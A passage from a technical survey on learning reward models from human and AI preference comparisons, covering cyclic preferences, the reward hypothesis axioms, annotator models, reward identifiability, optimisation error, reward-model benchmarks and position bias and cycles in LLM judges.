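*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes a compromise approach, separating preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a standard decomposition, the transitive score of an outcome is its average log odds against all outcomes, counting zero for itself. In the attention example, this gives A, B and C scores of 0.27, 0.53 and −0.80. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the original log odds leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log odds of 0.66. The cyclic part shows how much the scores leave out, but not why. In this example, the true values were transitive, and uneven attention caused the cycle.

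It is also uncertain how often a single person has cyclic preferences. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites several experiments that found such preferences and other work that disputes how common they are.

Without a single score, training needs a different objective. Nash learning from human feedback is meant to find a language model whose responses win at least half the time against any other model's. In the three-response cycle, the solution gives each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution always gives the same response if and only if that response beats every other. This can happen even when the other responses form a cycle among themselves.

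Filtering a pool of responses still requires a ranking. One option is to rank them by their average win probability against the rest of the pool, but the order then depends on what else is in the pool. In the three-response cycle, all the averages are 50 percent. Adding an exact copy of B raises A to 56 percent and lowers C to 44 percent, because A beats B and B beats C. Adding a copy of C instead of B puts B first.

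## From compared behaviour to new environments and tasks

A summary or a program is a single outcome, but the behaviour of a robot or a software agent takes place over many steps, and annotators usually compare short stretches of it. Developers then use the learned reward to rank whole runs, general strategies, and behaviour in environments where annotators made no comparisons.

An environment has states, such as the robot's position, and actions that the agent can take in each state. Its transition dynamics give the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A trajectory is the whole sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, and a fragment is a finite stretch of one. If each transition earns a reward r(s, a, s′), the return of a trajectory is

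G = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and its value is its expected return.

The return is a linear reward whose features are the discounted counts of each transition. In an environment with a hundred possible transitions, a hundred numbers are therefore enough to rank infinitely many trajectories, so comparisons of short fragments could in principle determine the ranking of all longer ones. The inference fails if the person's preferences don't add up over steps, if annotators judge fragments by something other than the rewards in them, or if the comparisons leave out transitions that matter later.

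### Preferences that a reward can express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives exact conditions for preferences to have this additive form. The preferences are between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of transitions. Each transition consists of what the agent observes at one step and the action it takes.

Four of their axioms come from expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. The continuity axiom requires that whenever A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C ties with B. Together, the four guarantee that each history has a utility u such that the person prefers distributions with higher expected utility. A transition's reward could then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but this amount may depend on everything that came before,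 whereas a Markov reward depends only on the current transition.

The fifth axiom makes a Markov reward possible. Write t·A for the distribution A with transition t placed in front of every history. For each t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as a tie between two mixtures. Taking B to be the empty history, with utility 0, gives

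u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

where r(t) is the utility of t alone. Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards. The five axioms are necessary as well as sufficient, and r is unique apart from its scale.

If γ(t) is positive, a preference for A over B implies a preference for t·A over t·B, so each comparison extends to longer histories. Koopmans's stationarity is the same kind of requirement, and reported preferences can be free of cycles yet have no complete extension that satisfies it.

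Some reasonable preferences fail the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues discuss a designer who accepts only policies that take different actions in two states. For example, someone might want an assistant to bring flowers to one friend and wine to another, but not care who gets which. If the first friend gets flowers, wine is better for the second, so the axiom requires u(wine) > u(flowers) for the second visit. If the first friend gets wine, the axiom requires the opposite. No Markov reward can express this preference, because the reward for the second gift can't depend on the first. Recording the first gift in the state solves the problem, and a reward model that reads a whole conversation already has such a record.

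Goals with a constraint can violate independence instead. Suppose a developer wants the most useful behaviour whose expected safety score is at least zero. Option A has usefulness 1 and safety 0, and B has usefulness 2 and safety −1, so the developer chooses A. If each is mixed equally with an option of usefulness 0 and safety 1, both mixtures satisfy the constraint and the one with B is more useful, so the preference reverses.

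### What annotators judge in a fragment

Most work on learning rewards from behaviour assumes that annotators judge a fragment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in it. In chess, if only winning earns a reward, all unfinished fragments would then tie, however far ahead one player was. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare this assumption with two others:

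- The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V(s_T), the further reward that the person expects after the fragment's last state.
- The cumulative advantage is the sum of Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) over the fragment's steps. Here V\*(s) is the expected return of acting optimally from s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal action has advantage zero and any other action has a negative one.

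Their alignment axiom connects judgments of fragments to long-run preferences. It assumes that the person imagines some policy and transition dynamics, and prefers fragment h to fragment h′ exactly when they prefer the infinite future that starts with h and continues as imagined to the one that starts with h′. The imagined dynamics may be wrong, but the starting state must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. A second axiom requires that some reward r(s, a) represent the person's preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

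Under these axioms, some pair (r, V) reproduces all the fragment preferences through the bootstrapped return. The r in any such pair correctly ranks the lotteries over infinite trajectories. The person's mistakes about the environment go into V, which the developer can discard. In the pair that Marklund and Van Roy construct, the person's beliefs affect r only by subtracting the average reward per step that the person expects. Subtracting a constant from every step of an endless trajectory does not change the ranking.

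The theorem requires preferences between all fragments of every length, including fragments that the training environment can't produce. Marklund and Van Roy also tested the method with short fragments in a simulated five-by-five grid. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one. They made different choices, yet the method recovered the same reward from each, with an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. Learning was faster when both fragments in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

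The next table shows when unlimited data yield a reward that matches the person's preferences.

| How people judge | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes bootstrapped return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | yes | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | yes | no |
| Cumulative advantage | if their beliefs are correct | if their beliefs are correct | if their beliefs are correct |

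The bootstrapped model includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. Assuming partial return when people also value the end state can mislead a learner. Suppose action a earns 0 and action a′ earns 0.5 in the same state, but in the fragments shown, a leads to a state that the person values at 1, and a′ to one valued at −1. The fragments then score 1 and −0.5, so the person chooses the one with a about 82 percent of the time. If such pairs are common enough among those the developer happens to show, a learner that assumes partial return assigns a the higher reward.

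When people judge by cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs corrupt the reward under every learning model. Someone who thinks the robot can pass through the left wall will approve when it moves into that wall, so the learner will reward the robot for bumping into it. Correct beliefs guarantee only that the learned reward ranks policies correctly under the true dynamics. If the dynamics change, the ranking may be wrong.

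### Judging decisions by their regret

The cumulative advantage comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which uses its negative, the regret of a fragment. They prove that if people prefer fragments with lower regret, comparisons of all fragments of a fixed length determine which policies are optimal. Fragments made up of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the top of the ranking shows which actions are optimal in each state. The result holds even if the choices are noiseless.

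Partial return has no such guarantee. Suppose each step towards a goal earns −1 and the task ends at the goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step earn +1, so the best policy now avoids the goal forever. But both fragments in a comparison have the same length, so the constant cancels and the predicted choices don't change. One-step fragments also contain no information about the discount factor. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use fragments of this length.

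Knox and colleagues tested the regret and partial return models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had learned to steer a delivery van around a grid with known payoffs. The researchers gathered part of this data specifically to help the partial return model. On held-out choices, the regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the partial return model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With small datasets, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With the largest datasets, rewards learned under either model led to near-optimal policies.

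The results are good evidence that people consider where a fragment starts and ends, but weaker evidence that they judge by regret in particular. Because the van's moves had predictable results, regret equals V\*(s₀) minus the bootstrapped return calculated with V\*, so the regret and bootstrapped-return models agree whenever two fragments start in the same state. The participants had also just learned the rules and payoffs of a small grid, and few annotators of complex behaviour could know their task as well.

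### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Even if developers know how people judge, several rewards may fit all the comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly which rewards fit various kinds of data. The data are sufficient for a given use if all the rewards that fit them give the same result. This applies the idea of a forced ranking to whatever the developer wants to compute.

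Suppose people judge trajectory fragments by return and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Then exact win rates for all pairs of possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, because fragments may have any length and annotators can compare a single transition with an empty fragment. The comparisons do not constrain the rewards of impossible transitions.

Win rates for complete trajectories from the start leave more open. Choose any function Φ of states and replace the reward with

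r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along an infinite trajectory, all the Φ terms cancel except the first, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀). If Φ has the same value in every starting state, this constant cancels in every comparison. This change to the reward, known as potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Noiseless choices give no win rates, so they reveal only the order of the returns. As in the earlier example of squared rewards, the order may not determine which policy is best. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a gamble that earns 11 or −10 with equal probability is better than a guaranteed 0. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worse, although the order of the three outcomes would be the same.

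### When the door is unlocked

Rewards for impossible transitions can be set freely without any effect in the training environment, but they can determine the best policy in another environment. For example, a robot has two states, the hallway and the kitchen, and two actions, waiting and pushing the door. During training the door is locked, and the robot may start in either room. The table shows two possible rewards.

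| Transition | First reward | Second reward | Possible in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, wait, hallway | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Hallway, push, hallway | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Hallway, push, kitchen | 5 | −5 | no |
| Kitchen, either action, kitchen | 1 | 1 | yes |

Every trajectory possible in training has the same return under both rewards, so no comparison of those trajectories can distinguish the rewards, and neither can a held-out test in the same environment. Under both rewards, the best policy in the hallway is to wait.

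Now someone unlocks the door, so pushing always leads to the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Entering the kitchen is worth the reward for crossing plus 0.9 × 10, which is 14 under the first reward and 4 under the second. The robot therefore goes through the door under the first reward and stays in the hallway under the second. If crossing would wake a sleeping child, the second might be the true reward. The value a trained reward model gives the crossing depends on the model's features and initialisation.

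With some kinds of data, the problem also affects transitions that are possible in training. Suppose an action leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal probability, and the data determine only its average reward. Rewards of 0 for both outcomes fit the same data as 10 for x and −10 for y, or −10 for x and 10 for y. If the probability of x rises to 60 percent, the three averages become 0, 2 and −2, and larger rewards could produce any average. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every action whose dynamics change. Their theorem applies to rewards that depend on the resulting state, and to any data that could be calculated from Q-values, including demonstrations by an optimal expert.

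Regret is also calculated from Q-values, so the theorem covers choices based on regret. The regret model gives lucky and unlucky results of the same action the same score. This helps an annotator judge a decision fairly, but it hides how good each result was, which developers need to know when the probabilities change. An annotator who judges by partial return would favour a fragment that ends in x over one that ends in y if x earned more. Such comparisons avoid this ambiguity because they reveal the separate rewards, but they still provide no information about the locked door.

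### How many tasks remove the ambiguity

Training tasks with the door unlocked would supply the missing comparisons. In general, varying the environment reveals more of the reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how many tasks this takes when a person demonstrates the best policy instead of comparing two policies. They split the reward in each task into a known part that describes the task and an unknown part θ that stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, the known part might reward parking, and θ might include courtesy to pedestrians.

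In their basic setting, θ assigns a number to each state. They prove that two versions of θ lead to the same optimal policies in every task exactly when the two versions differ by a constant.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ quickly. In each state, the person either stays there forever or moves to a reference state whose reward is fixed at 0. Staying shows that θ plus the task reward is at least 0 in that state, and leaving shows that it is at most 0. The agent then adjusts the task rewards and repeats the test, which halves the range of possible values for every state at once. If θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine it to within 0.01, however many states there are.

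Usually the agent can't choose its tasks. It then proposes a policy for each new task, and the person corrects it only if the policy falls short of the best by more than ε. For rewards with d unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, Amin and colleagues give a method that makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

such mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. The method keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true weights and acts on the weights at its centre. A mistake shows that the true weights favour the person's policy over the agent's, whereas the central weights did not. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller one. The proof uses only the fact that the person's policy beats the agent's by more than ε, so a comparison with any policy that much better would serve as well as a demonstration.

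With ten weights and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes, and with a thousand weights it is about 14 million. Amin and colleagues also prove that the worst-case number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d. The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. If the tasks are all alike, the agent may copy the first correction successfully for years without learning the rest of θ, then fail on the first task that is different.

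### What annotators believe they saw

All these results assume that annotators know which behaviour they are judging. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because it seemed to have grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback as a judgement of what the person believed had happened.

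In Lang and Forré's model, a trajectory ξ has a vector φ(ξ) of features that matter to the person, and its return is w·φ(ξ) for unknown weights w. The person sees an observation o, such as a video, forms a belief ψ(o) about the features, and gives feedback w·ψ(o). They prove that if developers know φ and ψ, and every φ(ξ) lies in the span of the beliefs ψ(o), then the feedback determines the return of every possible trajectory. If w could be any vector, the span condition is also necessary.

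This is the span condition for Bradley–Terry rewards, applied to believed features in the data and true features in the trajectories to be ranked. Lang and Forré's main results assume numerical feedback. But when the feedback is comparisons with known win rates, the differences between believed features must span the differences between true features.

Their example concerns an evaluator who judges code by its security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four pieces of code and misses the vulnerability in one. Because they never believe that a vulnerability is present, their feedback is consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one. A reward learned from this feedback could favour insecure code.

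Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, solves the problem, even though the evaluator still misses the vulnerability in the other piece. The two vulnerable pieces have identical true features, and the evaluator's beliefs about them differ only in the vulnerability. If the evaluator prefers the piece that seems safe 90 percent of the time, the weight on vulnerabilities is −log 9, or about −2.2. A reward model that used the true features would predict an even split and learn nothing from the comparison. Comparisons among the five pieces are then enough to determine all four weights.

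Developers will rarely know exactly what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré therefore allow a substitute model, provided it covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If the feedback also determines all returns under the substitute, the inferred returns are correct. A more flexible substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model does. Lang and Forré suggest building a substitute from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but they describe this proposal as preliminary.

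### Small errors after optimisation

A reward model trained on finite data has errors even where the comparisons would determine the reward in principle. Developers usually measure these errors on behaviour like that in the training data, then train a policy to maximise the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error on the training distribution doesn't ensure that the final policy has low regret. A policy's regret is the difference between the best achievable value and its own value, both measured by the true reward.

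Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, all equally common in the comparisons, with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. The learned reward is correct for 999 of them but gives the worst one a reward of 2. Its average error is 0.002, and it ranks 99.8 percent of pairs correctly. The policy that maximises it always chooses the worst behaviour, so its regret is 1, the highest possible.

If the learned reward's error is small enough, the policy optimised for it is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best policy. Under the learned reward, the optimised policy scores at least as well as the best policy, so its true value can be lower only if the learned reward underrates the best policy or overrates the optimised one. Let e be the learned reward's average error on the training data. If a policy makes no behaviour more than C times as common as it was in the data, the average error on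 that policy's behaviour is at most C·e. If this holds for both policies, the regret, which is the gap between their true values, is at most 2C·e.

In the example, C is 1,000, so the bound is 4, which is too large to be informative. For the bound to guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. This requirement soon becomes impractical as behaviour gets longer. With ten actions available at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ action sequences, and a policy that always picks the same one can make it 10²⁰ times as common as it is in uniformly random data.

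Limiting the optimisation reduces the damage. Suppose a developer draws n behaviours at random from the same 1,000 and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. No behaviour is then more than n times as likely to be chosen as it would be with a single draw. With 16 draws, the overrated behaviour is chosen 1.6 percent of the time. The average true reward of the chosen behaviour rises from 0.50 with one draw to a peak of about 0.94 with 31, then falls to 0.90 with 100 draws and 0.37 with 1,000.

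## Tests of trained reward models beyond the compared pairs

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons withheld from training. These come from the same annotators and the same kinds of prompt as the training comparisons, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. High accuracy shows that the model has learned what makes one response better than another in such pairs. It provides no evidence about rankings of responses to different prompts, which depend on per-prompt constants that these pairs don't determine.

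Other tests reword the inputs, move to new domains or look for cycles, and each bears on a different condition.

### Rewording the inputs

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests invariance by altering RewardBench, a widely used set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Its 28 transformations are meant to preserve the meaning of the text, or at least the ranking of the two responses. Some are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the response. Others imitate ordinary noise through typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a Python program.

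The test of the altered pairs covered ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that read both responses and pick one. Accuracy fell substantially across models and transformations, in many cases below the 50 percent expected from guessing. One reason appears in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the correct solution always puts its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, so part of the original accuracy came from recognising the format. The scoring model with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

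Most of the transformations change both responses in the same way, so they test whether the model's order stays consistent under rewording. A few are stricter, such as one that adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. A reward model is sure to pass this test only if such comments barely affect a program's score. Failing it is less clearly a flaw, since a misleading comment does make a program slightly worse.

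The drop in accuracy also understates how many rankings changed, because the model now correctly ranks some pairs it had ranked wrongly. If accuracy falls by 15 points, the model has reversed its ranking of at least 15 percent of the pairs, and possibly many more.

Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations. To the usual squared error they added the penalty

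10(r(x) − r(x̃))²,

where x̃ is the same prompt with a paraphrase of the response. This is a stronger requirement than coherence, because it pushes each response towards a tie with its paraphrase. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after the transformations.

| Subset of RewardBench | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
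| Chat, harder pairs | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halves the loss of accuracy on both chat subsets, partly because the penalised model is less accurate on the original pairs. On ordinary chat, the drop shrinks by 7.4 points, 3.1 of which come from this lower starting accuracy. On safety, the penalised model is less accurate both before and after.

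Training on paraphrases alone also helped with the other transformations. On ordinary chat, the average loss from these fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. Reasoning improved too, although HelpSteer2 has no explicit coding or arithmetic examples. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or supplied such picks as training data, Llama 3 70B judged the penalised model's results better in up to 59 percent of cases. Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases, so a check with human judges would be useful.

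All these pairs already had labels, so the experiment measures whether a reward model still ranks them correctly after rewording. A model could pass this test for every transformation and still rank summaries and programs incorrectly relative to each other.

### New prompts, new domains

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of which are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users. In five of the six domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing achieves 25 percent. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. The next table compares the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which had the best average score, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model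 used as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several correct answers | 102 | 81.2 | 81.1 |

A reward model can detect off-topic answers almost perfectly and still fail on a third of the cases that test an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. Its average score over familiar domains is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a new one. The table also doesn't show how reward models perform on tasks absent from their training, because although the prompts are new, developers may have trained the models on many mathematics and safety questions.

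The last domain, unlike the others, tests the sizes of reward differences as well as their signs. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model gets credit for scoring all the correct answers above all the wrong ones, and further credit if the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. Suppose it gives red 3, green 2 and a wrong answer 1.8. The order is right, but the gap between the two equally good answers is five times the gap between green and the wrong answer. Training a language model on these rewards would mostly teach it to answer "red".

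Malik and colleagues found that scores on the benchmark correlate well with results when a reward model picks the best of several responses. A high score wasn't enough to ensure good results in reinforcement learning, where performance could fall sharply if the reward model and the language model being trained came from different model families. A reward model that works well for one developer can therefore be a bad choice for another.

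*RMGAP* (2026) is a better test than most of whether a reward model takes the prompt into account when comparing responses. Each of its 1,097 instances has four responses in different styles and, for each response, three paraphrased prompts that call for its style. The correct choice depends on the style requested but not on how the request is worded. A reward model that ignored the prompt would choose the same response every time and be right for only a quarter of the prompts. But each choice is still among responses to one prompt, so adding a different constant to all the rewards for each prompt would not change the results.

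*RM-OPD* (2026) trains specialist judges in three domains and combines them into one generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgments as text. On chat questions outside those domains, the combined judge was right 61.0 percent of the time, up from 59.4 percent before training. Training the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three domains instead lowered its accuracy to 58.1 percent. On creative writing, the combined judge beat the mixture-trained model by 5.3 points at picking the best of several responses but lost to it by 2.8 points on pairs. Most of the accuracy on new domains therefore seems to come from the underlying language model, with the judge's training raising or lowering it slightly.

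*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for software agents, between tests on new agents and tests on new benchmarks. It learns a representation of an agent's whole run that is meant to separate runs with different outcomes. Separation is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores above a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is chance). On runs from an agent absent from training, the average AUROC was 0.795 after training on one other agent and 0.835 after training on two, close to the roughly 0.86 for agents seen in training. On a new benchmark, the representation did no better than an untrained encoder, regardless of how many benchmarks were used in training.

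New agents and new benchmarks differ with respect to the span condition. A new agent attempts the same tasks, so the differences between its good and bad runs probably resemble differences seen in training. A new benchmark can depend on features that never varied in the training runs, in which case the data don't determine the weights of those features. The result comes from a single method, and another representation might transfer better, but it is a reason not to treat transfer across agents as evidence of transfer across tasks.

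*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) lists benchmarks for other languages, for images with text, and for embodied agents, along with research questioning whether accuracy on narrow, fixed datasets predicts results in use. A benchmark in Korean or on images extends the range of prompts, but it tests rankings between prompts only if its labels compare responses across prompts, and most reward benchmarks lack such labels. The Poolwise ratings are an exception because they share one scale across prompts.

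### Cycles in pairwise judges

A reward model that gives each response one number always passes a cycle test, even before training, because any such scores give a transitive order. The test is informative for a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one, because nothing in its design prevents it from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such models now supply many of the labels that human annotators used to supply.

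In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare other models' answers to the same instructions. Random verdicts would make 25 percent of triples cyclic, because two of the eight possible results of three pairwise comparisons form a cycle. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent of the instructions, not much better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4 percent when the answers came from models of clearly different quality and on 8.5 percent when all three models were about equally good.

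Averaging over instructions removed the outright cycles between models, but the rankings remained unstable. A common procedure compares every model with one fixed baseline and ranks them by win rate. When Xu and colleagues tried each of their 20 models as the baseline, only four models kept the same rank throughout.

Results for later judges are mixed. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the test skips some triples that cannot form a cycle. Skipping them raises the rate that random choices would produce. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises the literature as finding that cycles are common, vary with the task, and are worse in weaker judges.

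A low average rate of cyclic preferences can hide documents where cycles are common. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measured four judges from the GPT-4o-mini generation and found that 0.8 to 4.1 percent of their triples were cyclic, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On the worst document for Mistral Small 3.1, 30.4 percent of triples were cyclic, more than random choices would produce on average. Cycles tended to occur where the competing texts differed only subtly, so a developer who trains on such labels will find them least consistent where finer judgment would be most useful.

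### When the verdict depends on the order of presentation

A more basic requirement is that the judge's preference between two responses stay the same when their order is swapped. Otherwise, its preferences aren't a relation on responses, because they also depend on which response came first.

Recent judges still often give inconsistent verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight language models compare responses containing advertisements in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent in 31.4 percent of cases on average, and in 24.4 percent for the best judge. This inconsistency can strongly favor one position. In a test on news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one.

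*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports smaller figures, but it uses a different measure, which is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. This net bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Three newer reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, were expected to stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038.

Let f₁ be the share of pairs where a judge picks the first position in both orders, and f₂ the share where it picks the second in both. On all other pairs, each position wins once. Without ties, the net bias is |f₁ − f₂|/2 and the share of inconsistent pairs is f₁ + f₂, which is at least twice the net bias. Qwen 3 8B was therefore inconsistent on at least 38 percent of pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the lower bound is 0.4 percent, but the true figure could be much higher, because a judge with equal f₁ and f₂ has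 no net bias however large they are.

Many developers present each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This makes the answers symmetric, but it can create conflicts that a count of strict cycles misses. Suppose the verdict depends on position for a against b and for b against c, while a beats c in both orders. The developer then records a ∼ b, b ∼ c and a ≻ c, and no complete, transitive order preserves all three. Rates of strict cycles measure only failures of acyclicity, so they may understate how often Suzumura consistency fails.

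Position bias explains only part of the inconsistency. Xu and colleagues found that for more than 96 percent of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its verdict on at least one comparison when the order of the responses was swapped. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but it still produced some cycles even among comparisons whose verdicts didn't change with order. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the position bias but made cycles more frequent.

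Another remedy is to have the judge score each response separately, which rules out cycles among the scores for the same reason as in a reward model. When the judge scores against a written rubric, each version of the rubric gives a complete, transitive ranking, but the ranking can change with the order of the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this effect. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by one measure, balancing the order of the rubric instead of keeping it fixed changed the top-ranked response for 21 to 38 percent of prompts.

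### Utilities fitted to a language model's own choices

Some researchers treat the language model itself as having preferences, so their results concern its own choices rather than a reward model's account of human choices. Their work is relevant here because it follows the same procedure of collecting some comparisons, fitting a utility function, and using it to rank everything on the list.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models to choose between two at a time. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to query in full, so the researchers began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often. They fitted utilities to the models' choices, then added pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and few comparisons so far.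 They usually repeated each question ten times and showed the outcomes in both orders.

The utility model gives each outcome a mean and a standard deviation, and predicts choices from them using the same formula as Fang and colleagues' reward model.

As evidence of completeness, Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively each model chose, on average, across repeated and reordered versions of a question. Larger models were more decisive. But the prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so models had to choose even for any pairs they had no basis for ranking. They also note that decisiveness alone could reflect random arrangements. To test transitivity, they sampled triples of outcomes and estimated the probability of a cycle, which fell below 1 percent for the largest models. The fitted utilities of larger models also predicted withheld choices more accurately.

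*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes a recent test of the same kind, in a replication where seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, chose between outcomes in four domains: religion, animals, countries and policy. Utilities fitted separately to each model and domain predicted 94.4 percent of withheld choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent in every case. However, the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

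This is good evidence that one ranking describes most choices within a list, but it does not test whether the ranking extends to new outcomes. Each outcome has its own free parameters, so the fitted model makes no prediction for an outcome missing from the training data. Each withheld choice is between two outcomes that other comparisons have already placed in the ranking, so predicting it mostly requires chaining those comparisons, such as inferring that A is preferred to C because A is preferred to B and B to C.

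Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to estimate utility from the language model's internal state. A probe can score a new outcome, so withholding whole outcomes rather than pairs would test whether the ranking extends to outcomes the probe wasn't trained on.

The distinction also matters for their attempt to change a model's preferences. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, using 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes and keeping a fifth for testing. The average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. Success on the test questions would show that the new preferences are consistent with each other, but almost every outcome in those questions would already have appeared in training.

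*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce a language model's numerical judgments about a person's preferences. The judgments fail this test. The paper adds that passing would have established the utility only for the items and prompts tested.

### Whether the format creates the preference

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes altered the utilities. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options, and placed the choice after long software logs. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated, which is evidence that these changes don't affect the broad ranking much. A correlation over a wide range of outcomes is less informative about pairs with similar utilities,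 because their order can reverse without lowering the correlation much.

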